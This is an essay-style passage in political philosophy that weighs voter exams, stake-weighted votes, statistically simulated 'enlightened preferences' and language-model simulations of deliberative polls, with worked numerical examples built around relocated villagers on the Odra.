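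More importantly, he answers that we can't infer from a good general record whether a particular reform will work. He seems right about this, though his conclusion favours whatever system is already in place, a result he calls perhaps uncomfortable. Where democracy is established, his conclusion gives people a reason to keep it. In a country that had always excluded women, it would have weakened Mill's argument that society would be better governed if women could vote, but not his other argument, that excluding them was unjust.

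The same distinction affects the case for giving young people heavier votes. Gibbons objects that although their greater stake in the future might lead them to choose better long-term policies, their immaturity might cancel out this benefit. This is a fair objection if the purpose of the heavier votes is to get wiser decisions. But Angell's main argument rests on young people's stakes themselves, so it would hold even if they judged no better than older voters.

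### What the objection shares with the stakes view

People who would fail an exam often have different interests to defend from people who would pass. Morris reports a poll that sorted American adults by whether they knew which party controlled each chamber of Congress. The low-knowledge group was younger, poorer and more exposed to rising prices. They disapproved of President Trump's handling of prices by a margin of 40 points, compared with 30 points among high-knowledge adults. An exam based on those two questions would have excluded the people whom inflation hurt most.

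Politicians already have a reason to neglect such people. In Angelucci and Prat's model, an official seeking re-election gives each group weight in proportion to its size and to how well informed it is, because voters can't reward what they don't notice. They estimate that 77% of the best-informed group would be confident enough to bet on a true news story at odds of three to one, compared with 50% of the least informed. If we use these figures in the model, a member of the best-informed group gets about one and a half times as much weight as a member of the least informed. That supports Brennan's claim that equal votes don't produce equal influence. But people without a vote would get no weight at all in this model, which is the danger Malcolm also sees in excluding them.

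The stakes view therefore explains what is unfair about an exam better than the idea that voters should match the population. An electorate can match the population and still ignore the people with the most to lose. If the Polish government had drawn 1,000 people at random from the villages and the 2.5 million downstream, about three in four such samples would have included no villagers. The lottery would have avoided the demographic objection but usually left the villagers without a vote on the loss of their homes.

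## Do people with more at stake judge better or worse?

Whether the people with the most to lose are also the best judges depends on what they have to judge. A villager in Nieboczowy might have known what she would lose by moving, but not how the move would affect other people or whether the polder would work. A large stake is not equally good evidence of competence about one's own interests, other people's interests, and the means of achieving a goal.

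### What affected people know

Defenders of democracy have often claimed that each person is the best judge of her own interests. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* suggests they don't need such a strong claim, and proposes a "necessary interlocutor" principle instead, which requires only that a person take part in deliberation about her interests. A villager might be wrong about whether she would be happier in a city, but planners who never asked her would not know which neighbours she relied on, and could easily make a worse mistake.

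Part of what she knows is what she wants. *Democracy and Knowledge* distinguishes the wishes that go into a decision from the beliefs, and discusses the philosopher Åsa Wikforss's point that having a preference is not a matter of competence. Someone who wants to stay near her parents' graves can't be incompetent at wanting it. But if she expects to be lonely in the new village, she is making a prediction that could be wrong.

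Affected people may also know things that others need to know to choose good means. *The Epistemology of Democracy* (Anderson 2006) treats democracy as a way of pooling information spread among people with different experiences. Anderson argues, for example, that community forestry groups in South Asia were worse at solving problems because they suppressed women's participation. In much of the region, women gather most of the firewood and fodder. A group that closes part of a forest to let the trees recover needs to know where else households will get their fuel, because people with no alternative will probably ignore the closure.

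The women's stake and their knowledge came from the same work, so the case is better evidence for the value of experience than of having a stake. A family new to the village would need firewood as badly as anyone but would not know where to find it. Experience also has limits. A villager on the Odra probably understood what other villagers would lose, because they all faced the same move, but that did little to help her understand a family in Wrocław whose flat had flooded in 1997.

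### Méndez's information gap

Méndez (2021), in *An Epistemic Problem for Epistocracy*, uses this kind of knowledge to argue against restricting the vote. She grants that uninformed voters often support policies that defeat their own aims. Brennan's example is the 2008 American election, when Republicans and Democrats both wanted the economy to grow. Republicans believed that cutting taxes and spending would help and Democrats believed the opposite, so they couldn't both be right.

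Méndez accepts that well-informed voters would be better at choosing the content of a policy. But a policy also has what she calls a form, the way officials carry it out, and people's preferences about form come from their daily lives. The people who passed a voter exam would mostly have similar backgrounds and know little about how everyone else lives. Méndez thinks the most plausible reading of epistocrats is that they define competence as having the relevant information. If so, the voters who passed the exam would not meet the epistocrats' own standard.

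Gibbons (2022), in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, doubts that this information matters so much. Making a policy achieve its intended effects takes a good deal of political knowledge, which uninformed people lack by definition. Even if the gap is real, the benefits of better-informed voting could outweigh it. He adds that an easy exam would let many people through, and that nobody has measured how far their preferences would differ from everyone else's. The problem would also be smaller under plural voting and the enfranchisement lottery, because neither confines the vote to an elite.

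In reply, Méndez (2023), in *The Severity of the Information Gap Problem for Epistocracy*, gives the example of Transantiago, a public transport system that Chile introduced in 2007. The planners didn't know enough about which routes mattered most to passengers, and had to make changes afterwards. A passenger doesn't need to know anything about politics to know how often her bus should run. Méndez also argues that plural voting has the same fault as excluding uninformed people, because it deliberately gives their preferences less weight.

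The bus case is a good answer to Gibbons's doubt about whether the information matters. It is much weaker evidence against epistocracy, because Chile was a democracy in 2007 and the passengers could vote. A vote for a president or a party carries almost no information about bus routes. Méndez recommends methods that carry more, such as participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. An epistocracy could consult people in similar ways. Gibbons doesn't make this reply, but it is probably the best one open to an epistocrat.

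Consultation might work less well for people without a vote, because officials would have less reason to act on what they heard, a danger Malcolm takes from Mill. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* adds that if people were excluded as incompetent, others might take what they said in public discussion less seriously. The information gap is therefore a strong reason to ask affected people what they know, but only an indirect reason to give them votes.

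### Does a stake make people learn?

Someone with more to lose has more reason to study a decision, but little of that reason comes from her vote. Suppose that the move would cost a villager the equivalent of €100,000, and that the polder is worth 1/3,600 of that, or about €28, to a person downstream. If everyone else in an electorate of 2.5 million tossed a coin, one vote would have a 0.05% chance of deciding the result. Voting the right way rather than the wrong way would then be worth about €50 to the villager and a little over one cent to the person downstream. In a real vote, opinion usually leans one way, so both figures would be far smaller.

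Heavier votes would give the villager a stronger motive to study the plans. If each of the 700 villagers had 3,600 votes and everyone else still tossed a coin, a single villager would decide the result about 3% of the time, and a correct vote would be worth about €3,000 to her. A voter downstream would decide it about 60 times less often than before, but he already had almost no reason to study the plans. Weighting votes by stake might therefore make the electorate more competent where it matters, because it would give more power to people who would then have a reason to use it carefully. It would also increase the harm if those people judged badly.

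People with a lot at stake also learn for reasons that have nothing to do with voting. A villager had to decide whether to repair her roof, sell early or wait for a plot in the new village. She needed to know when the move would happen and how much compensation she would get, but had little use for a hydraulic model. A stake in a decision is therefore better evidence that someone has studied how it affects her than that she has studied how it affects others or whether it will work.

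A motive to learn is not much use without the time and education to act on it. In the poll Morris reported, American adults who knew less about Congress were also more exposed to rising prices. Granholm's undergraduate thesis, *The Demographic Objection and the Limits of Competence* (2023), cites Brennan's observation that poor Democrats' opinions on subjects such as trade protection resemble those of uninformed voters. This could mean that poor people have had less chance to study economics. But a worker whose job depends on a tariff may support it for good reasons of her own, so her opinion alone doesn't show that she is ignorant.

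Supporters of voter exams hope people would study to pass. Méndez objects that people without a vote would have even less reason to stay informed. If one vote is worth as little as the figures above suggest, both effects are probably small, except among people who value having a vote for its own sake.

### Recognising who knows more

People who can't study a question themselves could still judge well by relying on someone who has. This is roughly what Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope for when they leave it to engineers to persuade the voters. It works only if people notice who is more competent and give that person's opinion more weight.

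Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, tested whether pairs of people do this. In the experiment, as described in Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China worked in pairs on a visual task that each pair repeated 256 times. A faint target appeared in one of two consecutive displays. Each man indicated which display he thought it was in and how confident he was. If the two disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, decided for both.

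When the two partners disagreed, the better one was right about 70% of the time, yet he adopted the weaker one's answer in more than 40% of cases. The weaker partner adopted the better one's answer only about half the time. If the better partner gave way at random 40% of the time, his decisions would be right in 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% of disagreements, compared with 70% if he never gave way. The real loss was probably smaller, because each man could use the other's confidence to decide when to give way.

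The men still treated each other as near equals when the researchers showed them how well each was doing, and when they earned money for correct decisions. Having a stake in the right answer therefore didn't help them work out whom to trust. Bahador Bahrami, one of the researchers, suggests that people may want to share responsibility for mistakes, or may not want to exclude anyone. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that members of small groups tend to match each other's confidence, which hides differences in ability.

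The bias depends on how people reach a decision. *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* reports experiments in which some pairs negotiated a joint answer without first deciding privately. In these pairs the more reliable partner had more influence, as they should. All of this evidence comes from pairs looking for a faint target, with no conflict of interest, so it is only suggestive about public meetings. But it gives some reason to doubt that discussion will always give expertise its proper weight, even among people who would gain by getting the answer right.

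### When a stake distorts judgement

On the Odra, people's interests did conflict. Under one legal rule for such conflicts, a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, even if nobody believes she would favour it. Financial and medical advisers often have to disclose their interests for a similar reason. A stake can bias people without their noticing, and others can't reliably tell when it has.

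However, a stake disqualifies people mainly when they are judging for others. Nobody asks a patient to leave the decision about her operation to someone with less at stake, because the decision is supposed to serve her interests and there is nothing wrong with her favouring them. The surgeon's stake is a problem if he earns more by operating, because he is supposed to be advising on her behalf.

A villager was in the patient's position when she considered what she would lose by moving, but closer to the judge's when she considered whether protecting 2.5 million people justified that loss. The people downstream also had a stake in the answer, though each had a smaller one. A court can replace a judge who has a stake with one who doesn't and still hear from the parties, who have the most to lose. If a vote on the polder had excluded everyone with a stake, the only voters would have been people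 from outside the river basin, who would have known least about it.

In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) measured how much a stake distorts what people report. They put 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors and grocers, in the Indian city of Amravati into groups of about five neighbours. Each owner ranked the group's members, including herself, by how much a US$100 grant would raise their profits. They then gave the grant to a randomly chosen third of the owners. The average return was about 9.5% a month, but it was between 24% and 30% for owners whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third.

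The rankings still predicted returns after the researchers controlled for many recorded characteristics, so the neighbours knew things that an official with a database would have missed. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, by Masetto and Ubfal, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error. The knowledge seems to have come from familiarity, since people reported visiting another member of their group an average of 22 times in the previous month. It didn't require a stake in the grants, because many of the owners believed their answers were only for research.

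The other half of the owners learned that their answers would affect who got the money. According to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, the person their group ranked highest would receive extra lottery tickets for a grant. This made people's reports about profits, income and assets less accurate, lowering the correlation with the true figures by 30% to 34%. People favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends.

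Hussam and colleagues interpret this as deliberate misreporting, which is plausible because neighbours who believed nothing was at stake gave more accurate answers. Voters with a stake might similarly know a policy was bad for most people and support it anyway. The result would be the same as if they had misjudged the policy, but giving them more information would not help, and a test of knowledge would not detect the problem.

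The researchers partly corrected the distortion by paying some groups for truthful answers, which gave people a stake in the truth as well. Someone who reported what she believed earned, on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage. According to J-PAL, these payments more than doubled the accuracy of reports when a grant was at stake. Nobody pays voters for judging a policy correctly, so they lack this incentive.

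The payments improved people's reports about their neighbours but did little to improve their reports about themselves. So if voting weights depended on people's own accounts of their stakes, similar payments would probably not stop them from exaggerating.

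## Simulating what informed citizens would want

A state could let everyone vote and then correct the result for ignorance, instead of excluding uninformed people with an exam. A statistician would estimate how the same people would have voted if they had been well informed, and this estimate would decide the election. Political scientists call such estimates *enlightened preferences*. They developed the method to study public opinion, but in *The case for modelled democracy*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) argues that it deserves serious consideration as a way of choosing governments.

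### How the method works

An interviewer asks each person which policies or candidates she supports, records traits such as her age, income and religion, and gives her a short quiz about politics. From everyone's answers, a statistician fits a regression, an equation that estimates how likely a person is to support a policy given her quiz score and her traits. With a single trait, the equation can take this form:

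log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bK + cX + dKX

p is the probability that she supports the policy, K is her quiz score, and X is 1 if she has the trait and 0 if she doesn't. The statistician chooses a, b, c and d to fit the survey as closely as possible. Each additional trait adds its own c and d.

The last term allows knowledge to affect groups differently. Caplan suggests on Econlib that learning more might make rich people favour markets and poor people favour government. For another example, suppose the policy is a tariff on steel and X marks steelworkers. If b is −0.3 and d is 0.4, each extra correct answer lowers the left-hand side by 0.3 for most people but raises it by 0.1 for steelworkers. A teacher who gets two of the six questions right and has a 50% chance of supporting the tariff would have a 23% chance if she got all six right. For a steelworker with the same score and a 70% chance, the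 chance would rise to 78%. Without the last term, more correct answers would have to move both chances in the same direction.

The statistician then sets everyone's K to the maximum, leaves their traits as they are, and averages the new probabilities. The result estimates the share of people who would support the policy if everyone could answer every question. It can differ from the share of supporters among people who actually answered every question, because they tend to be richer and better educated than the public.

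In the earlier example of 40 advantaged and 60 disadvantaged voters, informing everyone would raise the average chance of voting correctly from 0.564 under universal suffrage to (40 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.7)/100 = 0.62, while the exam would lower it to about 0.555. The simulation does better than the exam because it adds knowledge without increasing the advantaged group's share of the electorate.

### How much knowledge changes opinion

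Althaus applied the method to many American survey questions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). Ahlstrom-Vij reports that in these simulations, full information changed an individual's probability of supporting a policy by an average of 12.8 percentage points, but the public's overall support by an average of only 6.5 points. The second figure is smaller because people move in both directions. For example, if three quarters of people moved 12.8 points one way and a quarter moved 12.8 points the other way, overall support would change by 6.4 points. The informed public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government.

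The effects in elections tend to be smaller. Bartels found that incumbents in six American presidential elections did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, but the same candidates would have won. Similar studies found that informed voters would probably have changed the result in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones, where voters had more parties to choose from. According to *As We Like It* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, 2023), informed voters do not consistently favour any one side. In the Swedish elections, parties on the right would have gained 2.7 points on average.

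Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. He used the 2017 British Election Study, in which interviewers asked 2,194 people how they had voted and tested their political knowledge with six questions. He dropped two of the questions as too easy and fitted his model to the 1,467 people who had voted and given complete answers. In this group, support for remaining in the EU rose from 49.4% to 54.5% when he set everyone's knowledge to the maximum in the model.

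He and William Allen later reanalysed the same survey. They filled in missing answers statistically, weighted the respondents to represent the population better, and divided them into fully informed and not fully informed. The estimated effect of information was about twice as large.

| Model | Rise in support for Remain |
|---|---|
| Ahlstrom-Vij, main model | 5.1 points |
| Ahlstrom-Vij, without party and union membership | 6.3 points |
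| Ahlstrom-Vij, with authoritarian attitudes added | 2.5 points |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, with party | 9.7 points |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, without party | 10.6 points |

Remain received 48.1% of the votes in the referendum, so any of these increases would have given it a majority, ranging from 50.6% with the smallest to 58.7% with the largest. Because the estimates agree on the direction, they are some evidence that better-informed people would have been more likely to vote Remain. But the largest effect is about four times the smallest, which is a serious problem if the estimate is to replace the vote count.

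### Is this still democracy?

Brennan called the idea government by "simulated oracle" in the Los Angeles Times (2016) and classed it as a form of epistocracy. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks this classification is mistaken. Everyone takes part in a modelled democracy, and he thinks it follows the people's wishes more closely than an ordinary election does, because a person's real preferences are the ones she would have if informed.

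Ahlstrom-Vij defends this claim by considering regret. Suppose a voter supports a policy that cuts immigration because she believes it will help the economy, and later learns that it harms it. She will probably regret her vote, and this regret will differ from her disappointment that other people voted the same way. He explains that she regrets it because she acted against what she had wanted all along.

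This is convincing for a voter who keeps the same aim and corrects one false belief. It is less convincing for a simulated public, whose members have not had any beliefs corrected. A quiz about who holds which office doesn't show which beliefs they would give up. Knowing more might also change a person's aims, in which case her earlier vote did express what she wanted at the time.

Ahlstrom-Vij denies that acting on people's informed preferences is paternalistic, because votes affect others as well as the voter. A villager's vote on the polder also affects others, but she would have more reason than most to object if officials replaced her opinion about losing her home with an estimate of what she would want if she were informed.

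Brennan's label seems more accurate if we look at who has power over the result. Of the 100 voters in the example, 12 disadvantaged and 32 advantaged people have the relevant knowledge. If the regression estimates the effect of knowledge separately for each group, the simulated votes of all 60 disadvantaged people depend only on the answers of those 12, so each of the 12 in effect casts five votes, while each of the 32 casts 1.25. The answers of the other 56 people then make no difference. Simpler regressions do use their answers, but mainly to estimate how the groups differ.

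The simulation therefore gives more formal power to informed people but keeps each group's share of the total vote the same. This largely answers the complaint that epistocracy would under-represent disadvantaged groups. It may not satisfy Estlund's requirement that every qualified point of view could accept the arrangement, since an uninformed person might still ask why her better-informed neighbour's answers should replace her own. It also creates a new opportunity for fraud, because an informed advantaged person could quadruple her influence by telling the interviewer she was disadvantaged.

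### What should stay the same?

Enlightened preferences are supposed to be the ones people would have if they were informed but otherwise unchanged, and it is hard to say what should count as unchanged. The statistician has to hold some traits constant to learn much about any particular person, but if he held all her attitudes constant, knowledge could have no effect on her preferences.

Ahlstrom-Vij holds traits such as income, religion and party constant, but prefers to leave out authoritarian attitudes. People may be born with a tendency towards them, but being informed from an early age might affect whether the tendency develops. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen apply similar reasoning to party loyalty. Someone who learned what the parties stand for might switch to another one, and a model that held her party constant would not show this change.

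Statistics alone can't settle how much of a person's outlook belongs to her and how much results from ignorance. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of several reasonable models. Somebody would then have to decide which models were reasonable, and in a close election that choice could determine the winner.

Researchers must also choose what quiz score counts as fully informed. In Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen's study, 26% of respondents reached the required score, which corresponds to answering all six questions correctly. "Fully informed" therefore meant about as knowledgeable as the top quarter of the public, which is a modest standard for a decision as complicated as leaving the European Union.

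Ahlstrom-Vij defends short quizzes by citing the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who found that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. The choice of questions may therefore matter little for measuring general political knowledge. However, some subjects probably require a different kind of knowledge. In *Attitudes to biotechnology*, Sturgis, Cooper and Fife-Schaw (2005) estimated what a better-informed public would think about biotechnology, where knowing some science is likely to be more useful than knowing the names of ministers.

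A governing party might rig the questions, as it might with a voter exam. Brennan suggests using an established test, such as the American citizenship exam, or letting the public choose the test democratically. He thinks people who can't judge trade policy may still be able to say what a good voter should know.

### Differences the survey does not record

Even with a perfect quiz, the method might wrongly count a difference between people as an effect of knowledge. Among the 60 disadvantaged voters in the example, those who have the knowledge vote correctly 70% of the time and the others 60% of the time. The example assumes that knowledge causes this gap, but a survey would produce the same figures if knowledge had no effect in either group and the people who followed politics had a different outlook, perhaps because more of them belonged to unions. Informing everyone would then leave the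 average at 0.564, but the simulation would still predict 0.62.

Preferences can also lead people to acquire knowledge. Caplan points out that people who know a lot about reptiles buy more reptiles, probably because they already liked them. He expects this to matter less in politics, since few people study international trade for fun. It may still have affected the British estimates, because people who felt strongly attached to the European Union had more reason to follow politics.

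Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if a critic can name a missing trait, the solution is a better model. If she can't, he thinks she is demanding certainty, which no electoral system can provide. This is a fair answer to someone who merely says there might be a bias somewhere. But Ingham and Wiens gave a specific reason to expect unrecorded differences between informed and uninformed people. A larger survey would not solve the problem, because both explanations in the example fit the figures perfectly.

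### Would politicians still have to listen?

This method gives two people with the same traits the same simulated vote, even if one supported the government and the other opposed it. Caplan notes that the statistical error term might be better described as "person-specific preferences". He thinks this is less of a worry in politics than in shopping, because everyone gets the same policy and only the overall distribution of opinion matters.

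If interviewers had recorded only standard traits such as age, income and region, the villagers on the Odra would have received the same simulated votes as people nearby whose homes were safe. Recording whether people would have to move would solve this, but only if somebody thought to include it and enough of the villagers were well informed. Ahlstrom-Vij cites a rule of thumb that even the rarest category should contain at least 10 people. He would probably not model an electorate of fewer than 1,000, so a vote among the 700 villagers alone would have been too small.

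He considers whether a political quiz ignores the kind of knowledge that comes from going hungry or experiencing racism. He answers that the model preserves such knowledge by holding income and race constant. That may work for experiences that most members of a recorded group share, but it works less well for Méndez's example of bus passengers, whose knowledge depends on which route they take.

Parties would compete for modelled votes, as Ahlstrom-Vij accepts, and would therefore pay less attention to movements based on ignorance. They would also have less reason to worry about an uninformed person who was angry for a good reason, unless informed people with similar traits were angry too. She could not punish the government at the next election, because her own answer would have little effect on her simulated vote. The result would also be much harder to check, because volunteers can recount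 ballots but few people could check a regression like Ahlstrom-Vij's, which estimates 67 numbers.

Ahlstrom-Vij is more worried that people would not feel heard. He imagines a protest movement that gets a referendum on its demands and then loses to a simulated majority. Research on obedience to law suggests that people will accept a decision they dislike if they believe the authorities listened to them. He thinks long interviews about people's opinions and reasons would do more than a ballot paper to make them feel heard. Some people would probably appreciate the interview, but others might be even angrier if an official listened to them for an hour and the government then did the opposite of what they wanted.

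These objections don't apply if the simulation has no formal power. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen present it mainly as a way to test politicians' claims about "the will of the people". They argue that this would be more egalitarian than relying on stated preferences, because privileged people tend to be better informed and so their stated preferences match their real wishes more closely. Cardiff University's *How to vote well* proposes that voters could consult a model to learn how an informed version of themselves would probably vote, and then make up their own minds. A voter who thought the model had missed something important about her life could ignore it.

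### Asking people after they have learned more

Another way to find out what informed people would want is to inform some people and ask them. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. Since the same people answer both times, the change in their opinions can't be due to a lasting difference between people who follow politics and people who don't.

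Althaus objects that a few days of study do not make anyone fully informed. Someone who has followed politics for years has built up knowledge and habits of thought that affect how she interprets new facts. The organisers also influence the result by writing the briefing and choosing the options. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the result, like a simulation, represents a hypothetical public, because most people never took part in the discussion.

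Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both methods to the same people and got broadly similar estimates. Knowledge had a strong effect on individuals, but much of it cancelled out, so overall opinion changed modestly on most issues and substantially on a significant minority. The agreement between the methods is probably the best evidence that the regressions measure an effect of knowledge, because deliberative polls have different weaknesses. It supports the regression method in general, but it can't show which of the five referendum models was right.

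If the two methods usually agree, a deliberative poll seems the better basis for a decision. Its participants can explain why they changed their minds, and other citizens can judge whether those reasons are good. But it is expensive, and like the enfranchisement lottery, it could easily miss a group as small as the villagers.

### Simulating the public with language models

Some researchers hope to avoid the expense by replacing the participants with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give the model a description of a person, ask it to answer as that person would, and then provide information and ask again, which requires no new survey on the question. But if nobody has fitted the model to real answers, its answers may be wrong even before it receives the information. A regression with an intercept, by contrast, always reproduces the average of the answers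 it was fitted to.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this against a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers used six language models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended reasoning switched off. For each model, they created 498 simulated citizens using the age, sex, province, occupation and party in real respondents' records.

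| Share in favour of resuming, among those choosing a side | Real panel | Six language models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After receiving information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

The information made the real panel slightly more favourable to the reactors, but made the simulated citizens less favourable in five of the six models. After the discussion, every model produced a majority for stopping construction, the opposite of the panel's decision. The results were similar when the simulated citizens couldn't read each other's arguments, so the discussion didn't cause most of the change. All six models correctly named the panel's decision when the researchers asked about it directly, so missing facts about the case didn't cause the failure.

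*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on America in One Room, a 2019 American deliberative poll, using descriptions of up to 526 participants. After the real event, participants' hostility to the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Three models exaggerated this change by a factor of five to seven, and one showed almost no change. GPT-5.1's answers became more hostile, by 0.50 points, and on 12 of 47 policy questions they moved in the opposite direction to the participants' answers.

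The comparison is not quite fair, since the real participants held discussions and met experts while the models received only the briefing. But in another test, the researchers replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, and hostility in the answers of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 fell by 0.75 points. A model's answers can therefore change for reasons unrelated to learning about politics.

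Simulated groups may also agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated the discussions of 100 human groups working on a logic puzzle, starting each simulated member with a real person's initial answer. The simulated groups reached full agreement about 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their agreement was not a sign that they had the right answer.

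Language models do better when researchers train them on real people's choices. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes models trained on volunteers' choices between pairs of policy proposals. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample gave a more accurate estimate of the whole population's preferences than the sample alone. However, the volunteers' choices reflected their existing preferences, and no similar record exists of what those people would choose if they were informed.

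Another possibility is to use language models to inform real people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to chatbots, most of them about policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered. The proposals that gained support in these conversations tended to be the ones that had gained support in the polls. This relationship did not appear in a control group that talked about travel. The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The private chatbot conversations, which can provide information but don't require anyone to listen to a person from the other party, did not.

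There is currently more evidence for using language models to help citizens learn than for using them to predict what citizens would think afterwards. The studies above did not test the strongest models now available, which might do better. A simulation would have to match the results of several real deliberative polls before anyone had a good reason to rely on it.

### Combining simulation with stakes

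Simulation can change a person's vote, but it still counts each person equally in the final average. A government could also weight the simulated votes by stake. If s is a person's stake and p is the probability that she would support a policy if informed, the stake-weighted support is the sum of s × p over all voters, divided by the sum of s.

On the Odra, suppose that 10% of the 700 villagers and 80% of the 2.5 million people downstream supported the polder at first. If they were all informed, 30% of the villagers and 85% of the people downstream would. We can give each villager a weight of 3,600 and everyone else a weight of 1.

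| Support for the polder | Votes as cast | Simulated informed votes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80% | 85% |
| Weights based on stakes | 45% | 57% |

The polder passes easily under equal weights, whether or not people are informed. Under stake weights, it fails on the votes as cast but passes on the informed ones. A supporter of stake-weighted voting could therefore accept the simulation as a way of correcting mistakes and still hold that the villagers should have more say. The simulation would not help set the weight of 3,600, because it estimates which option an informed villager would choose, not how much she would lose if she didn't get it.

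## What the formal models say about the right weights

Log-odds weights come from a model in which one option is right for everybody and each voter tries to identify it. Stake weights come from a model in which different options suit different people, and each person votes for the one that suits her. Each is the best possible weighting in its own model but can give bad results in the other.

### When one answer is right for everyone

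Suppose exactly one of two options is right, and before the vote each is equally likely to be right. Each voter independently picks the right option with her own probability p.

Now take any pattern of votes. If option A is right, everyone who voted for A was right and everyone who voted for B was wrong. The probability of this pattern is then the product of p for all of A's voters, times the product of 1 − p for all of B's voters. If B is right, A's voters contribute 1 − p and B's voters contribute p. Because the options were equally likely at the start, A is more likely to be right if the pattern is more probable when A is right than when B is. Dividing both probabilities by the product of 1 − p for all voters leaves a simpler condition:

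product of p/(1 − p) for A's voters > product of p/(1 − p) for B's voters

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so A is more likely to be right if the weights log(p/(1 − p)) of its voters add up to more than those of B's voters. No rule, weighted or not, can give the group a better chance of being right than always choosing the more probable option.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the political scientist Bernard Grofman presented this result in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush had discovered it independently, and researchers in pattern recognition already knew the mathematics.

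Shapley and Grofman consider five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. If one of the best two decides alone, the decision is right 90% of the time. If all five have equal votes, it is right only 87.7% of the time, because the three weaker members can outvote the best two. With natural logarithms, the log-odds weights are 2.20 for each of the best two and 0.41 for each of the other three. The best two then decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. This rule is right 92.7% of the time, so the weaker members improve the decision when their votes are given these smaller weights.

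Each person's weight depends only on her own competence, but her influence also depends on who else is voting. In a group whose members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, so the third member outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. If the first member improves to 65%, her weight rises to 0.62. Any two members then outweigh the other one, so the best rule becomes one vote each, even though the third member's competence and weight have not changed.

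Stakes do not appear in the proof. Suppose everyone would gain from the right decision, but some would gain much more than others. The total gain from the right decision is the sum of everyone's stakes, no matter who voted for it, so the group should maximise its chance of being right. A person who could lose her home in a flood should therefore have no more weight in a vote on whether a dam will hold than an equally competent person who lives on a hill.

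Stakes can still affect how sure the group should be before it acts. If building an unsafe dam would do nine times as much harm as rejecting a safe one, the group should build only if the dam is more than 90% likely to be safe. The total weight in favour must exceed the total weight against by more than log 9, or about 2.20, the weight of one person who is right 90% of the time. A similar adjustment applies if one option was more likely to be right before anyone voted, but neither adjustment changes anyone's weight.

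Shapley and Grofman do not intend their model for cases where people's preferences differ so much that they could not agree, even in principle, on what would make a decision right. They add that many apparent disagreements about goals are really about consequences. That is true of some opposition to the polder on the Odra, but a villager who accepted every engineering forecast could still have had good reason to vote against losing her home.

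### When people's interests differ

In the model behind stake weights, everyone knows which option is better for her and votes for it. In a choice between x and y, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's priority rule gives each person the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where I measures how well her interests fare and f can give priority to the worse off.

They prove that x then wins if and only if the total good, meaning the sum of f(I) over all voters, is greater under x than under y. If f(I) = I, nobody has priority, and the total is the ordinary sum of everyone's interests.

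To prove it, let d be f(I(x)) − f(I(y)) for each person. People with a positive d vote for x with weight d, and people with a negative d vote for y with weight −d. The weight for x minus the weight for y is therefore the sum of d over everyone, which equals the total good under x minus the total good under y. So x gets more weight than y exactly when it produces more total good.

The proof needs no assumption about probability, so it holds whether or not neighbours have similar interests or one option was more likely to win from the start. It does require everyone to vote for the option that is better for her, and officials must know how much each voter has at stake, but not which option is better for her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that once the weights are fixed, nobody can gain by voting for the option she likes less.

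The theorem concerns voting weights, which differ from the power to change a result. Suppose three people each have a stake of 2, a fourth has a stake of 1, and votes are weighted by stake. Any two of the first three outweigh the other two people combined, so the fourth can never change the result, although she has a seventh of the votes. Some voting theorists would say she has no power at all. But a rule that gave her some power would sometimes choose the worse option, because the total good is greater on whichever side has at least two of the larger stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore apply proportionality to weights, and note that the difference between weight and power hardly matters in a large electorate.

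### Why each pair of options needs its own weights

With more than two options, a person may care a lot about one comparison and little about another. Suppose Ewa, Jan and Olga must choose a site for a clinic, and the sites would benefit them as follows.

| | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewa | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Jan | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Olga | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 5 |

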